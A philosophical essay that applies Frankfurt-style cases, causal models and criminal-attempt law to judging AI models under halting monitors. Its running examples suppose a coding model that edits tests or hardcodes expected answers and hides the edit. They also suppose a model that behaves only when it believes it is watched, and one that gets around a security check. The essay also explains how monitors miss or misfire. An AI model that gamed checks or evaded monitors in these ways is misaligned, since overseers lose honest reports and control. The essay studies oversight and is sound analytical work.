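3. Determinism and Black together do take it away. If Jones were going to choose McCain, his right brow would have furrowed by t1, and Black's device would have stepped in. Since his left brow furrowed instead, Black can be sure of the outcome.
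4. Black does nothing to Jones, so the fact that he and determinism together close off the alternatives is irrelevant to whether Jones is responsible.
5. If Jones is *not* responsible, then, it isn't merely because he couldn't have chosen otherwise.

This is ingenious because an incompatibilist can accept the story without conceding anything at the start. If the argument works, determinism may still threaten responsibility, but not merely by removing alternatives.

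Widerker and Goetz object to the third step. Once Jones's left brow has furrowed, Black's device doesn't stop him from beginning to decide on McCain. The link between the brow and the decision shows that he won't begin to, but not that he can't, unless determinism takes away that ability, and the second step doesn't allow Fischer to assume that. Black's confidence in the link doesn't take the ability away either, just as knowing that a friend will order coffee doesn't stop her from ordering tea.

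They also doubt that a person controls beginning to decide, since nobody would know how to obey an instruction to begin deciding on something and then immediately stop. And they object to Fischer's inference from Black's irrelevance to the irrelevance of alternatives. If a stranger knows that you have an elderly mother, it follows that you have one. The stranger's knowledge is irrelevant to whether you should look after her, but the fact that you have a mother is relevant.

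Fischer replied in 2013 that his argument has a different form, because Black is one way of *making it the case* that Jones has no alternative. Stoody (2015), in *Defending Frankfurt*, accepts that this escapes the example of the mother. He still thinks the argument fails, because for all Fischer has shown, determinism may have removed every alternative before Black could contribute anything. Cohen makes a related point about explanation. If determinism rules out alternatives, then determinism plus a lecture that Lisa is giving across town also entails that Jones can't choose otherwise. The lecture has nothing to do with whether Jones is responsible, but it doesn't follow that his lack of alternatives is irrelevant too. Fischer needs Black to help *explain* why Jones has no alternative, and that is hard to establish to an incompatibilist's satisfaction.

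Widerker and Goetz's rebuttal seems right, and it also applies to monitors, because it distinguishes predicting an act from preventing it. If a program could predict every edit to the test file but not stop any, the model would still be free to make them all. A lock on the file would prevent the edits without predicting them.

### Doing without a sign

Stoody quotes a case with no prior sign, which Alfred Mele and David Robb proposed in 1998. Bob is considering whether to steal Ann's car. At t1, Black starts a process in Bob's brain that will make him decide to steal it at t2, an hour later, unless he decides to on his own at that moment. The process doesn't depend on what Bob is thinking or on any sign of what he will decide. At t2, Bob decides to steal the car through his own deliberation, which nothing determines, and Black's process has no effect.

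Mele and Robb argue that Black's process would not be too late, because it doesn't have to wait to see what Bob does. They illustrate this with a machine that makes colored widgets. When a pellet hits its receptor, the machine makes a widget of the same color, and when two hit at once, it matches the color of the one on the right. Black's process is like the pellet on the left, which arrives on time and would have set the color if it had been alone.

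But Bob's deliberation might have been heading for a decision *not* to steal the car. Mele and Robb add that, by t2, Black's process has disabled the parts of Bob's brain that would produce any contrary decision. Stoody replies that Bob's deliberation could still have arrived at one of those disabled parts, much as Locke's man could have tried the locked door, which looks like an alternative that matters. David Hunt has suggested blocking every alternative. The critics reply that a world in which nothing else can happen is just a deterministic world.

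Widerker, who helped to develop the dilemma, later came to think that a case of this general kind succeeds. Lockie (2014) describes it in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*. Jones has promised to visit his uncle in the hospital before a critical operation, but on the way he meets Mary, an old flame who is in town for a few hours. While he is deliberating, a change in his brain makes him unable to decide to keep the promise. He doesn't notice, continues deliberating as before, and decides to spend the afternoon with Mary. Following Carlos Moya, Lockie replies that Jones could at least have deliberated in his uncle's favor until the change in his brain stopped him, and that we would then have excused him.

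The engineer could do something similar by making the test file read-only. She wouldn't need to predict anything, and an honest model might never discover the restriction. If a model did try to save an altered file, the failed attempt would be better evidence than a flagged sentence because, as Stoody and Lockie argue, a model runs into the block only if it tries to do what the block prevents.

### Watching until the last moment

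Cain argues that Kane's version of the dilemma depends on an ambiguity. When we say that nothing settles a choice until it happens, we might mean either of two things:

- At no single earlier moment is it already settled that the choice will happen.
- All the earlier moments taken together still leave it unsettled.

Kane's reasoning works if a free choice has to meet the second description. Cain thinks that people who believe in free choice ordinarily require it to meet only the first description, and that a controller can guarantee an event that does so.

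His example is a universe containing a single atom. The atom can't jump, but its movement is otherwise random, and it can get from any position to any other in whatever time remains. A controller outside this universe wants the atom to be at point P at time t. He adopts the rule that, for every whole number n, the atom must be less than 1/n of a meter from P when less than 1/n of a second remains. It must therefore stay within 10 centimeters for the last tenth of a second, within 1 centimeter for the last hundredth, and so on. If the atom breaks the rule, the controller still has time to move it to P himself. If it never breaks the rule, its distance from P shrinks towards zero, and since it can't jump, it must be at P at time t. But it could still have gone elsewhere at every moment before t.

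Cain doesn't claim that anyone could act freely in such a universe, only that the example shows Kane's reasoning is invalid. The example also shows a limit of alarms that he doesn't discuss. Suppose the controller takes over when the atom is half a meter from P with a twentieth of a second left. The atom might have come back by itself, because nothing limits its speed. Any path that misses P breaks the rule, but so do many paths that reach it. The controller can therefore completely control where the atom ends up without learning from his interventions where it would have gone.

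Cain also distinguishes a *positive trigger*, which sets off the backup, from a *negative trigger*, which signals that the backup won't be needed. Widerker's blush is a negative trigger. It can reliably show Black that he won't need to intervene only if it guarantees the decision, so Widerker's dilemma applies to it. A backup with only positive triggers never receives such a signal and keeps monitoring until time runs out. Most halting monitors work this way, so a run can finish without being halted even if there was no moment at which the monitor could have established that the model would behave.

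A real monitor can't apply ever finer rules up to the instant of a decision. If it checks once per token, there is a last check before t2, and Kane's problem applies again between that check and t2. But a halting monitor only has to prevent the act, not the decision, so unlike Black it can still intervene after the decision is made.

### Joe's taxes

Hunt and Derk Pereboom found another way to rely on positive triggers alone. Their device watches for something that the person must do before he could decide otherwise, but that wouldn't commit him to doing so. In one example from Widerker and Goetz, the trigger is thinking about Vienna. Pereboom's Tax Evasion is the most developed case. It has been through several versions, and Lockie prefers the following one.

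Joe is considering whether to claim a tax deduction for the registration fee he paid when he bought a house. He knows the claim is illegal, but he probably won't be caught, and if he were, he could convincingly plead ignorance. He has a strong desire to advance his own interests at other people's expense, though he doesn't always act on it. Only moral reasons could keep him from deciding to evade the tax, and only if he first gave them a certain amount of attention. He can give them that attention whenever he likes, but even then he could decide either way.

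A neuroscientist has implanted a device in Joe's brain without his knowledge. If it detects the required level of attention to his moral reasons, it will stimulate his brain so that he decides to evade the tax. Joe never pays that much attention to them, so the device stays idle and he decides on his own to make the illegal claim.

There are three paths through the story:

- Joe doesn't attend to his moral reasons and decides to evade the tax, as actually happens.
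- He attends to them, and the device makes him decide to evade the tax.
- He attends to them with no device in his brain, and he is free to decide either way.

With the device in place, Joe can't decide to pay. But his inattention at one moment doesn't guarantee that he will cheat, because he might start attending a minute later. Pereboom concludes that Joe is responsible for his decision although nothing determined it and he had no robust alternative. Joe could have attended to his moral reasons, but that alternative wasn't robust because he had no idea that doing so would set off the device and spare him the blame.

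Widerker and Moya object that Joe could have attended to his moral reasons, so we should blame him for failing to do so and only indirectly for his decision. Pereboom therefore changed the trigger so that Joe would have to imagine a fairly severe punishment vividly enough before he could decide against cheating. Lockie finds this puzzling. If only self-interest could move Joe, it is unclear why he is morally responsible at all, and if moral reasons could have moved him, he should have acted on them. Pereboom later added that stronger moral reasons would have been enough on their own.

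Stoody finds a different gap in the case, which is that Joe could go on indefinitely without imagining any punishment *or* deciding to cheat, so the device doesn't really ensure that he decides. Pereboom's Tax Cut, written to answer objections about timing, adds a deadline. Jones has two minutes in a voting booth to vote for or against a tax cut for people with high incomes like his, and the fine for not voting is large enough to ensure that he votes. He thinks the cut is slightly wrong. To vote against it, he would first have to imagine vividly that his boss had found out how he voted and refused to promote him. If he imagined this, a device would make him vote for the cut, but he doesn't, and he votes for it on his own.

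Here, something does ensure that Jones votes for the cut within two minutes, though nothing determines that he does so unaided. Stoody still thinks that Jones may be to blame for something earlier. If Jones knew that imagining the punishment was the first step towards voting as he should, he ought to have imagined it.

This objection leaves Pereboom's verdict on Joe in doubt. But the engineer can set the disagreement aside, because it is about what to blame Joe for. She needs the case only to show how the device works, and the two sides largely agree about that.

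### Alarms from innocent preconditions

The device in Joe's brain can keep him from deciding to pay his taxes by reacting to something other than that decision. If it had ever fired, the neuroscientist would have learned that Joe was attending to his moral reasons, but not that he was about to pay.

A halting monitor could work the same way with the good and bad outcomes reversed. Suppose that the coding model cheats only after noticing that nobody is supervising it. The company trains a probe to detect this and halts the model whenever the probe fires. If the probe never misses and the halt is fast enough, the model can't cheat. But noticing that nobody is watching isn't a plan to cheat, just as thinking about morality isn't a plan to pay tax. A night watchman has to notice that the manager has gone home before he can either take advantage of it or remember to lock up.

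An honest model might notice that it is unsupervised and say in its report that someone should review the file. The probe would halt it anyway. That alarm would not show a fault in the model, even though the monitor was working perfectly. If the model were instead working out how to keep a reviewer away, the alarm could show a fault.

There may be no fact about what the halted model would have done. Lockie raises this doubt about Joe, using Michael Dummett's example of a man who has led such a sheltered life that he has never been in danger, so that it may be neither true nor false that he would have been brave. Lockie thinks we can blame Joe for his inattention without settling what he would have decided if he had been more attentive, and that if determinism is false, there may be nothing to settle. A model that sometimes cheats and sometimes doesn't from the same starting point may be similar.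 There could be a definite chance that it would have cheated without there being a fact about what the halted run would have done.

### Necessary signs and sufficient signs

The company wants two different things from a sign, and they place separate demands on it:

- To make defection impossible by halting, the sign must be *necessary* for defection, so that the model never defects without showing it first. The halt must also come in time.
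- To show that the model was going to defect, the sign must be *sufficient*, so that a model that shows it always goes on to defect unless something stops it.

Imagine 1,000 coding runs, 10 of which would end in defection if nobody intervened. These invented figures show how four signs might perform:

| Sign | Runs that show it | Runs among them that would end in defection | Defections the monitor misses |
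|---|---|---|---|
| The model notices that it is unsupervised | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| The model writes a full plan for editing the tests and hiding the edit | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A sign as reliable as Frankfurt's twitch | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The words "edit" and "tests" appear in one sentence | 60 | 5 | 5 |

A monitor that halts the model whenever the model detects that it is unsupervised prevents all ten defections, but 190 of its 200 alarms stop a model that would have behaved. A monitor that halts the model only after it has written a full plan raises no false alarms but misses six defections. The twitch in Frankfurt's example would prevent every defection without a false alarm, so the example can lead people to assume that any sign good enough to stop an act must also show that the act was coming.

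A sign that is necessary for defection is no more likely to be sufficient for it, or vice versa. Defining a sign broadly enough to cover every route to defection makes it necessary but also brings in more honest runs, while a definition narrow enough to make it sufficient misses some defections. Real signs are neither necessary nor sufficient, but they can still be good evidence without being proof.

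Whether a sign proves a fault also depends on the model. Suppose that one model cheats every time it notices that it is unsupervised, while another almost never does. The noticing is equally innocent in both. But if the engineer knows the first model's pattern from runs that nobody stopped, she can conclude from an alarm on that model that it was about to cheat. The view that a prior sign proves no fault is too strong if it denies this. A sign that isn't itself a fault can still prove one when combined with the model's record.

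### The cost of an early warning

To fake a result by editing the tests, the coding model must first receive the task, find that its repairs fail, think of the edit, decide on it and open the file. Every honest run also includes receiving the task, and many include failed repairs. If a company halted its models as soon as they received a task, it would prevent all defections, but no work would get done and the alarms would not be evidence about any model.

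Later signs are better evidence, because fewer honest models get that far. But they leave less time to halt the model, and defection is less likely to require them, since a model can defect by another route. For example, it might leave the test file alone and write a function that recognizes the six tests and returns the expected answers. A monitor that waits for the model to open the test file would miss this.

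An early sign is also less likely to reflect an intention. Before t2, the monitor can detect at most a broader, earlier plan. The earlier the sign, the more likely it is to reflect only an inclination, a passing thought or a fact the model has noticed about its situation.

A company that moves its monitor earlier to gain time therefore weakens its claim to have detected intent. If it wants an alarm to count against the model, it should let the model reach a decision and halt it between t2 and t3. If the act would be too fast or too harmful to wait that long, it makes sense to halt the model on an early sign and treat the alarm as a reason to look more closely rather than as a finding against the model.

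## The view that only what moves the system counts

The flicker of freedom and the dilemma defense both concern what Jones could still have done. Frankfurt thought it mattered much more why Jones did what he did. In his view, a fact that does nothing to explain an act, such as Black's presence, should not affect how we judge the person who did it.

On this view, the engineer judges the model by whatever produced its behavior. An alarm matters if it is evidence about that cause, but a monitor that stayed idle doesn't matter.

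### A recipe for counterexamples

Critics have mostly attacked the details of Black's device. Kaiserman, in *Alternative possibilities in context*, thinks they underestimate Frankfurt's argument, because it offers a recipe for making counterexamples rather than a single one. The recipe starts from any case in which someone seems to have an excuse because they couldn't have done otherwise. Kaiserman's example is Ann, whose kleptomania both causes her to steal Cecilia's bag and makes her unable to do otherwise.

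In the second version, Ann decides to steal the bag for her own reasons, and her kleptomania would have taken over only if she had decided not to. She still could not have avoided the theft, but few people would excuse her. The two versions differ only in what caused the theft, so presumably the cause was what excused her in the first.

Frankfurt also offered an explanation for why the principle of alternate possibilities seems so obvious. When people say that they couldn't help doing something, we assume they are telling us why they did it. If we learned that Ann's kleptomania had played no part in the theft, we would think her excuse dishonest, even though it was true.

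The argument needs a limit. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, reports an objection from Carl Ginet about a man who believes he could stop the rain by saying a prayer, but doesn't bother. He couldn't have stopped it, but his inability doesn't explain why he didn't pray. If we ignore his inability for that reason, we seem to make him responsible for the rain.

Fischer's answer at the time was that the laws of nature made the rain inevitable in the actual course of events. A restriction he adopted later, in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence* (Fischer 2012), deals with the case more simply. Under it, a fact that doesn't help to explain an act can't settle whether the person is responsible *at all*, but it may still affect how responsible they are, and for what. The man may be to blame for not bothering, but he isn't to blame for the rain. Similarly, a coding model that leaves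 a file alone because nobody wants it changed deserves the same credit even if the file was secretly read-only and would have been safe anyway.

### Holding the process fixed

Fischer distinguishes two ways of being unable to do otherwise. A neurologist might directly control all of someone's desires and decisions, in which case the events that lead to the act also force it. Or the neurologist might only stand by, ready to intervene if the person showed any sign of deciding differently. Neither person could have done otherwise, but only the first is a puppet, and Fischer describes the second as "in charge without being in control".

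This approach still lets us consider what would happen in other circumstances. Fischer allows that the process behind an act has dispositions, and we can't describe those without mentioning such circumstances. How a fuse would respond to a power surge, for example, is a fact about the fuse even if no surge ever comes. The engineer can likewise ask what her model would do in other circumstances, as long as she leaves the monitor out of them.

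Fischer and Mark Ravizza made this into a test in a book of 1998. According to Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of that book, a person has the right kind of control over an act when it comes from their own *reasons-responsive mechanism*. The mechanism is whatever process actually led to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. To apply the test, we keep that process, remove anyone like Black, and ask how it would respond to different reasons. The full version has two requirements:

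- The process is *receptive*: it would recognize reasons to act differently, and the cases in which it did so would form an understandable pattern.
- It is *reactive*: in at least one possible case, it would act on such a reason.

Jones passes, because his deliberation could have led him elsewhere if he had seen a good enough reason and Black had not been there. But this standard is much too low for the engineer. Reacting to a reason in a single case is supposed to show that someone has the capacity to respond to reasons, so that we can fairly blame them when they don't. An ordinary thief passes, and so would a model that cheated on every job but one. A model that schemed cleverly against its principals might be extremely responsive to reasons. The engineer needs to know how her model actually responds, over many cases, to one particular reason, which is that she and the company don't want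 it to cheat. She can use Fischer and Ravizza's procedure, but she has to set her own standard for passing.

Suppose that, in a run where the monitor never intervened, the model's repairs failed and it considered editing the tests, but rejected the idea because the engineer needs to know whether the function works. If that reasoning led to its honest report, the monitor's presence doesn't make the report less honest. She would next find out what the same reasoning leads to when the deadline is tighter or the edit would be harder to detect.

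The engineer can treat an alarm run similarly. She can ask what the process in the model was responding to before the halt. Her wishes might have had no effect on it, or it might have been about to take them into account. The model gets no credit for the intact tests, because the halt explains why they are intact. Nor does the halt excuse the plan, which the model had already formed. Frankfurt says of the man who acts out of terror that his earlier decision may be relevant to an evaluation of his character, although it played no part in what he did. The engineer wants something close to an evaluation of the model's character.

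### A small causal model

The difference between judging what a model does and judging what moves it is easy to put into an equation. Let D mean that the model defects, S that the cause of the sign is present (here, a settled plan to rewrite the tests), and M that the monitor is on. Then

D = S and not M.

This assumes that the monitor never misses and that a model with such a plan always carries it out unless something stops it. While M is on, D is false whatever the value of S. If we set M to off, D equals S.

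Setting M to off differs from searching the records for runs in which M was off. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, uses the standard definition of an intervention, which fixes one variable's value and leaves the equations for all the others unchanged. The records might not meet that condition. If the company turned the monitor off only for dull jobs that gave the model no reason to cheat, the records would make the model look better than it is.

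Compare two models over 1,000 runs each. The honest model never forms the plan, while the blocked model forms it in 10 runs. With the monitor on, the company could truthfully say that neither model ever defects in deployment. With the monitor off, the blocked model defects 10 times.

The blocked model sets off alarms, but a third model, the deterred model, might not. It would form the plan in the same 10 runs, but only if it believed that no monitor was on. Its equation is S = (T and not K), where T means that it would cheat given the chance and K means that it believes a monitor is on. The invented figures below show what the engineer would see.

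| Model | Alarms, monitor on | Defections, monitor on | Defections, monitor off but the model believes it is on | Defections, monitor off and the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Deterred | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The deterred model's quiet runs are not Frankfurt cases, because its belief about the monitor is part of what moves it. To distinguish it from the honest model, the engineer has to turn off the monitor and also change that belief.

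### What an idle backup causes

Beckers applies causal models to Frankfurt cases directly. In his example, Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. The equations are:

- Smith dies if Jones poisons him or shoots him.
- Jones shoots if Black manipulates him.
- Black manipulates Jones if Jones doesn't use the poison.

One well-known definition identifies the poisoning as the cause of Smith's death because, if we hold fixed the fact that Black did nothing and take away the poison, Smith lives. If we take away the poison without holding that fixed, Smith still dies. Beckers gets the same result from two other definitions, including his own, and calls the causal structure "entirely unproblematic".

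He also criticizes an earlier theory by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, which would represent Black's whole strategy with one variable. The strategy then counts as a cause of Smith's death, although Black never carried out his threat. The equation D = S and not M has the same defect. In a quiet run, having the monitor on guarantees by itself that there is no defection, so the monitor would count as a cause of the model's good behavior even though it did nothing.

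The remedy is to distinguish having a monitor from being halted by it. Let H mean that the monitor halts the run. Then H = S and M, and D = S and not H. In a quiet run there is no plan and no halt, and only the absence of a plan explains why the model does not defect. In an alarm run there is a plan, and only the halt explains why the model does not defect. Under the new equations, the lack of defection is therefore credited to the model in the quiet run and to the monitor in the alarm run, as Frankfurt's argument requires.

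Daniel Filan makes a parallel point in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. On some definitions, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal would be achieved less well without the system or with its parts scrambled. Filan imagines playing Go fairly well, unaware that the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he blunders or disappears. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances of winning, but he is plainly not trying to lose.

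A commenter isn't sure the example works. If Filan cared only about his side winning, not letting Shin play was a failure to optimize. But Filan doesn't know Shin is there, and the commenter accepts that we should somehow judge goals by what the agent believes. Beckers has a similar requirement, which Jones meets because he thinks Smith's death depends on the poison.

Filan's example is a reason not to judge a monitored model by the difference it makes to results. If the company replaced the honest model with the blocked one and left the monitor on, the number of edited tests would stay at zero. That wouldn't mean the honest model's honesty was worthless.

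### Whether determinism still matters

Looking only at the actual process doesn't answer the deterministic horn of the dilemma, because determinism is a claim about the actual process, as Fischer pointed out in 1982. An incompatibilist can agree that a Black who never intervenes is irrelevant and still deny that Jones is responsible for a decision that earlier events made inevitable. Randolph Clarke, whom Fischer quotes in 2012, remains uneasy because, although Black has nothing to do with why Jones acts, if determinism is true, the processes that produce our acts also prevent them from being up to us.

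Fischer replies that Frankfurt cases show that a lack of alternatives doesn't excuse anyone by itself, and that it is then puzzling why it should excuse people when determinism is the reason for the lack. Speak (2007), in *The impertinence of Frankfurt-style argument*, doubts that the cases help at all. They depend on the claim that Jones would have done the same even if he could have done something else, and Speak argues that determinism threatens this claim just as it threatens the ability to do otherwise.

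The engineer doesn't have to settle the debate about determinism and blame, because calling a model misaligned doesn't have to mean that anyone deserves blame. The judgment is about what the model tends to do and why, and a model has tendencies even if determinism is true. A car whose brakes fail when they get hot is dangerous even if every failure was inevitable. Similarly, people who think that nobody is ever truly to blame still choose babysitters carefully.

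The verdict avoids the objection only if it claims no more than this. If the company said that the model deserved some penalty for its plan, as people who attempt a crime do under the law, incompatibilists could rightly object again.

If we fix every detail of a run, including the random numbers used to select each token, a deterministic model can respond in only one way. To ask how else it might have responded, the engineer has to let some details vary, and she needs a reason for choosing those details.

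List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system has free will if it is an agent with goals and beliefs, it has alternatives to choose from, and its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. The exact state of an AI system may determine what happens next at the level of circuits. But a description of its goals and beliefs is coarser and fits many exact states, which may lead to different acts, so more than one act can be open to the system at that level. List would use such a description only where it explains the system clearly better than a mechanical one does, which excludes thermostats and simple chess computers.

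If this is right, a model running on deterministic hardware may have alternatives, and the deterministic horn loses one of its premises. Kaiserman, responding to List's earlier work, objects that alternatives of this kind are too easy to have. Ann's state of mind shortly before the theft is compatible with someone giving her a drug that cures her kleptomania in time. By List's standard, even the compulsive Ann could have done otherwise, so the principle of alternate possibilities no longer excuses the people it was meant to excuse.

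That is a serious problem for List's use of alternatives, but the engineer can do without them. She needs only his account of control, on which an intention makes the difference to an act if two things are true:

- Without the intention, the agent would not perform the act.
- With the intention, the agent would also perform the act in other similar circumstances.

This means she should keep the plan and vary the details around it. List thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will in his sense. Beckers requires even less for control, since he thinks an AI system controls any act that results from the correct operation of its program. Neither has to settle whether determinism is true.

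### Whether the monitor is part of the system

The main objection to this view is that it requires judging the model apart from its monitor. If the company always runs the two together, it seems artificial to ask what the model would do alone. The monitor may be part of the system that the engineer should judge.

Neil Levy argued in "Counterfactual Intervention and Agents' Capacities" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2008) that an intervener can change what someone is able to do without ever intervening. Cova (2014) retells his example in *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual*. Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a phobia of deep water, and although she doesn't realize it, panic would overcome her if she attempted a rescue. She also doesn't know that a kindly neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain and will calm her fear if she decides to try. She doesn't try, and the child drowns.

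Jillian seems responsible for the death, because she would have succeeded if she had tried. Without the neurosurgeon she would have failed, and we could blame her only for not trying. Levy argues that the neurosurgeon's mere presence therefore gives her an ability that affects what she is responsible for. If an idle intervener can give someone an ability, another might take one away, so we can't assume that Jones has the same abilities with Black behind him as he has alone. In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy says there is no principled reason to count interveners who help and ignore those who hinder. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, say Levy thinks our intuitions about such cases are inconsistent.

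Cova describes several replies. Haji and McKenna deny that Jillian gains an ability. Clarke grants that she does, but argues that a lesson about omissions, such as not saving a child, doesn't carry over to acts like Jones's. Cova suggests that she may gain a possibility rather than an ability. If she carried a potion that suppressed her phobia, it would be possible for her to save the child, but she wouldn't be able to resist her fear until she drank it. An ability or disposition can also remain when it's impossible to exercise it, as when a cup is still fragile under a spell that prevents it from ever breaking.

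Cova also argues that Frankfurt doesn't need to compare Jones with an unwatched Jones, since people judge such cases directly. He gave 200 people a story about a security guard who decides on his own to steal a car, but has a device in his brain that would otherwise have made him decide to steal it. Of the 179 who agreed that the guard couldn't have done otherwise, 163 held him responsible. Nearly half of those said they had compared the story with one in which nobody was ready to force him, but almost none gave that comparison as their reason. Most wrote that he had made a decision or acted on his own. This is evidence of what people think and doesn't prove that they are right, but Levy's case also depends on an intuition about Jillian.

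The enchanted cup seems to me the right comparison for a monitored model, though the wrong example of a lost ability. The monitor makes defection impossible without making the model any less inclined to defect.

Cova's reversed version of Jillian's story is closer still. Jillian could save the child but doesn't want to, and a chip would have filled her with terror if she had tried. Cova thinks she is to blame for not trying but not for the death. The chip limits what she is responsible for without changing what her choice shows about her. Likewise, a halting monitor affects whether the tests get edited but not what the model was trying to do.

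Levy's argument still leaves the company with two legitimate verdicts, one on the blocked model with its monitor and one on the model alone. The model alone defects once in 100 runs. If the monitor catches 95% of its plans to defect, the two together defect about once in 2,000. A customer who buys both needs the second figure, but it holds only while the monitor works as well as it does now. If the company sells the model without the monitor, or the model starts to plan without showing the sign, the verdict on the model alone is the better guide.

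It is harder to say where the model ends. Physical location doesn't settle this, because Ann's backup was inside her own head. List attributes free will to an entire AI system rather than to the device it runs on, and someone might argue that the entire system includes the monitor. If a model regularly reconsidered its bad plans and dropped them, we would credit the model, as we credit a person whose conscience stops them in time. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's *own* points to the difference between this and being stopped by a monitor, but it doesn't show how an engineer could apply it to software.

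She could look at how the model's planning deals with the monitor. The model in OpenAI's July 2026 report treated a security check as an obstacle and found a way around it. If her model did the same with its monitor, the two would be working against each other, and it would make little sense to say they shared aims. The case for judging them together would be much stronger if the model submitted its doubtful plans to the monitor and abandoned those the monitor rejected, even when it could easily have carried them out.

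## The view that there is no defection without an act

Whatever the model wrote in its notes, it never saved an altered check in the engineer's test file or told her anything false. Defecting means *acting* against what one's principals want or permit, so on the fourth view the model hasn't defected, and she should withhold her verdict until it acts.

The distinction between a plan and an act matters because plans don't always lead to acts. People often drop plans, and sometimes they have to finish a plan before they can see what is wrong with it. Someone writes a furious resignation letter, reads it through and deletes it. A model might likewise work out which checks to rewrite and how to word its report, and only then write that the engineer needs to know whether the function works. If the monitor stops it just before that line, the notes will show the plan but not the model's reason for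 dropping it.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff thinks that the law should leave people who intend a crime a *locus poenitentiae*, a chance to decide for themselves to give it up. According to his argument, which Mendlow sets out in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, we may reason with such people or warn them, but punishing them at this stage treats them as though no good reason could still change their minds.

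A monitor that halts a model on signs of intent removes the model's chance to turn back. Lippke, in *Attempts and Renunciations*, calls people "unlucky" if the police interrupt them when they would have turned back anyway, because they can rarely prove it. A model that was about to drop its plan when the monitor halted it is unlucky in the same way.

The law of attempt is the most developed version of this view, because courts have long had to decide when an unfinished crime is already a crime. That law concerns what human defendants deserve, and none of the lawyers cited here applies it to AI models.

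### Where preparation ends

In American federal law, an attempt requires both the intent to commit a crime and a *substantial step* towards it that goes beyond mere preparation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025). The phrase comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that most states use as a guide. Under its section 5.01, a step counts only if it strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Lying in wait for the victim, scouting out the place or carrying tools made for the crime can be enough. The New Jersey Courts' jury instruction *Attempt* requires a step that shows "firmness of criminal purpose". In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which usually comes later than a substantial step.

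Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan would wait longest before calling something an attempt. As Lippke describes their view, nobody has attempted a crime until they have set something harmful in motion that they believe they can no longer control, so a gunman who is still taking aim has not attempted murder.

The three tests would apply to the coding run roughly as follows.

| How far the model gets | A substantial step? | More than merely preparatory? | Beyond its control? |
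|---|---|---|---|
| It writes that it could edit the tests | No | No | No |
| It writes a settled plan to edit them and hide the edit | No | No | No |
| It looks up who reviews changes to the test file | Possibly | Probably not | No |
| It opens the file and rewrites a check without saving | Yes | Probably | No |
| It saves the file and hands in the job | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the table, the reasoning trace counts as thought and the model's use of tools counts as conduct. This is debatable, because a plan in a trace is already text on a company's server, and a robber who writes out a plan has at least begun to prepare. But a model reasons by writing, so if every line of the trace counted as conduct, the model could hardly think without acting.

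Mendlow would ask why the difference matters. He criticizes an earlier writer, Francis Wharton, for saying that a thief loses his immunity once his intention makes an impression on the outside world. Mendlow objects that this identifies a difference between acts and thoughts without explaining why it matters. The engineer can answer that using a tool can do damage and is further evidence that the model meant what it wrote.

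The Congressional Research Service reports that courts seem to find a substantial step earlier when the crime is more harmful. That is a sensible way to decide when to intervene, and a company might similarly halt a model sooner if the model is working on a power grid. But higher stakes don't make the same step stronger evidence of what the model intends.

### Turning back

Under the Model Penal Code, someone who has taken a substantial step toward a crime can still avoid conviction by voluntarily and completely renouncing it. The renunciation isn't voluntary if the person stops even partly because something new has made the crime harder or detection more likely. It isn't complete if they are waiting for a better moment or have moved on to a similar victim.

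These conditions sort models quite well. A model that drops its edit because it has noticed the monitor hasn't renounced anything voluntarily. A model that leaves the test file alone but writes a function that just returns the six expected answers is still cheating by a different method.

Lippke tests the defense on a sniper who has his business rival in his sights and then walks away. The sniper might have stopped because he realized that killing is wrong, thought of his family, dreaded prison, or saw a police car. He might also have barely managed to stop himself, and kept the rifle. Lippke would excuse him if he stopped through a fairly independent exercise of reason and will, even for selfish reasons, but not if he stopped because of the police car, since he would probably have fired if he hadn't seen it.

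Yaffe (2014) takes a stricter view in *Criminal Attempts*, arguing that abandoning an attempt can justify a lighter sentence but never an acquittal, since the person has already committed the crime of attempt. US federal courts don't accept abandonment as a defense, while German law doesn't punish an attempt that the person abandons.

Saul Bellow's novel *Herzog* shows how hard the line is to draw. Herzog takes a pistol to his former wife's house, sees through the window that her lover is bathing Herzog's small daughter, and leaves. Robert Batey, introducing a symposium on the case, reports that Yaffe would find Herzog guilty of attempt because he set out resolved to kill. Michael Cahill agrees that it was an attempt but would accept the renunciation as a defense, and John Hasnas objects to any test that condemns someone like Herzog. Lippke admits that a similar case is a serious problem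 for his own view. If his sniper changes his mind only because the rival's wife and children step onto the porch, luck seems to have stopped him, just as it stopped the man who saw the police car.

Halting a model removes its chance to renounce its plan. If the police arrest someone after he has taken a substantial step toward a crime, it is no defense that he might have stopped later, but if they arrive before that step, he has not attempted the crime. The court doesn't know what he would have done in either case, so the law uses the step to decide whether he gets the benefit of the doubt. Lippke defends denying it after that step on the grounds that people have fair warning, and those who come that close to harming others can't complain much if nobody believes they would have turned back. This may justify the rule, but it doesn't make the guess about any one person more accurate. An engineer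 needs an accurate guess, so she shouldn't presume that a model halted late would have cheated or that one halted early would have behaved.

Even a model that turns back before defecting may be less well aligned than one that was never tempted. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes the temperate person, who feels no pull towards what is wrong, from the self-controlled person, who feels it strongly and resists. Both act well, but only the temperate person has the virtue. A temperate person can still notice the wrong option, just as a good programmer can see that the tests would be easy to fake without wanting to fake them.

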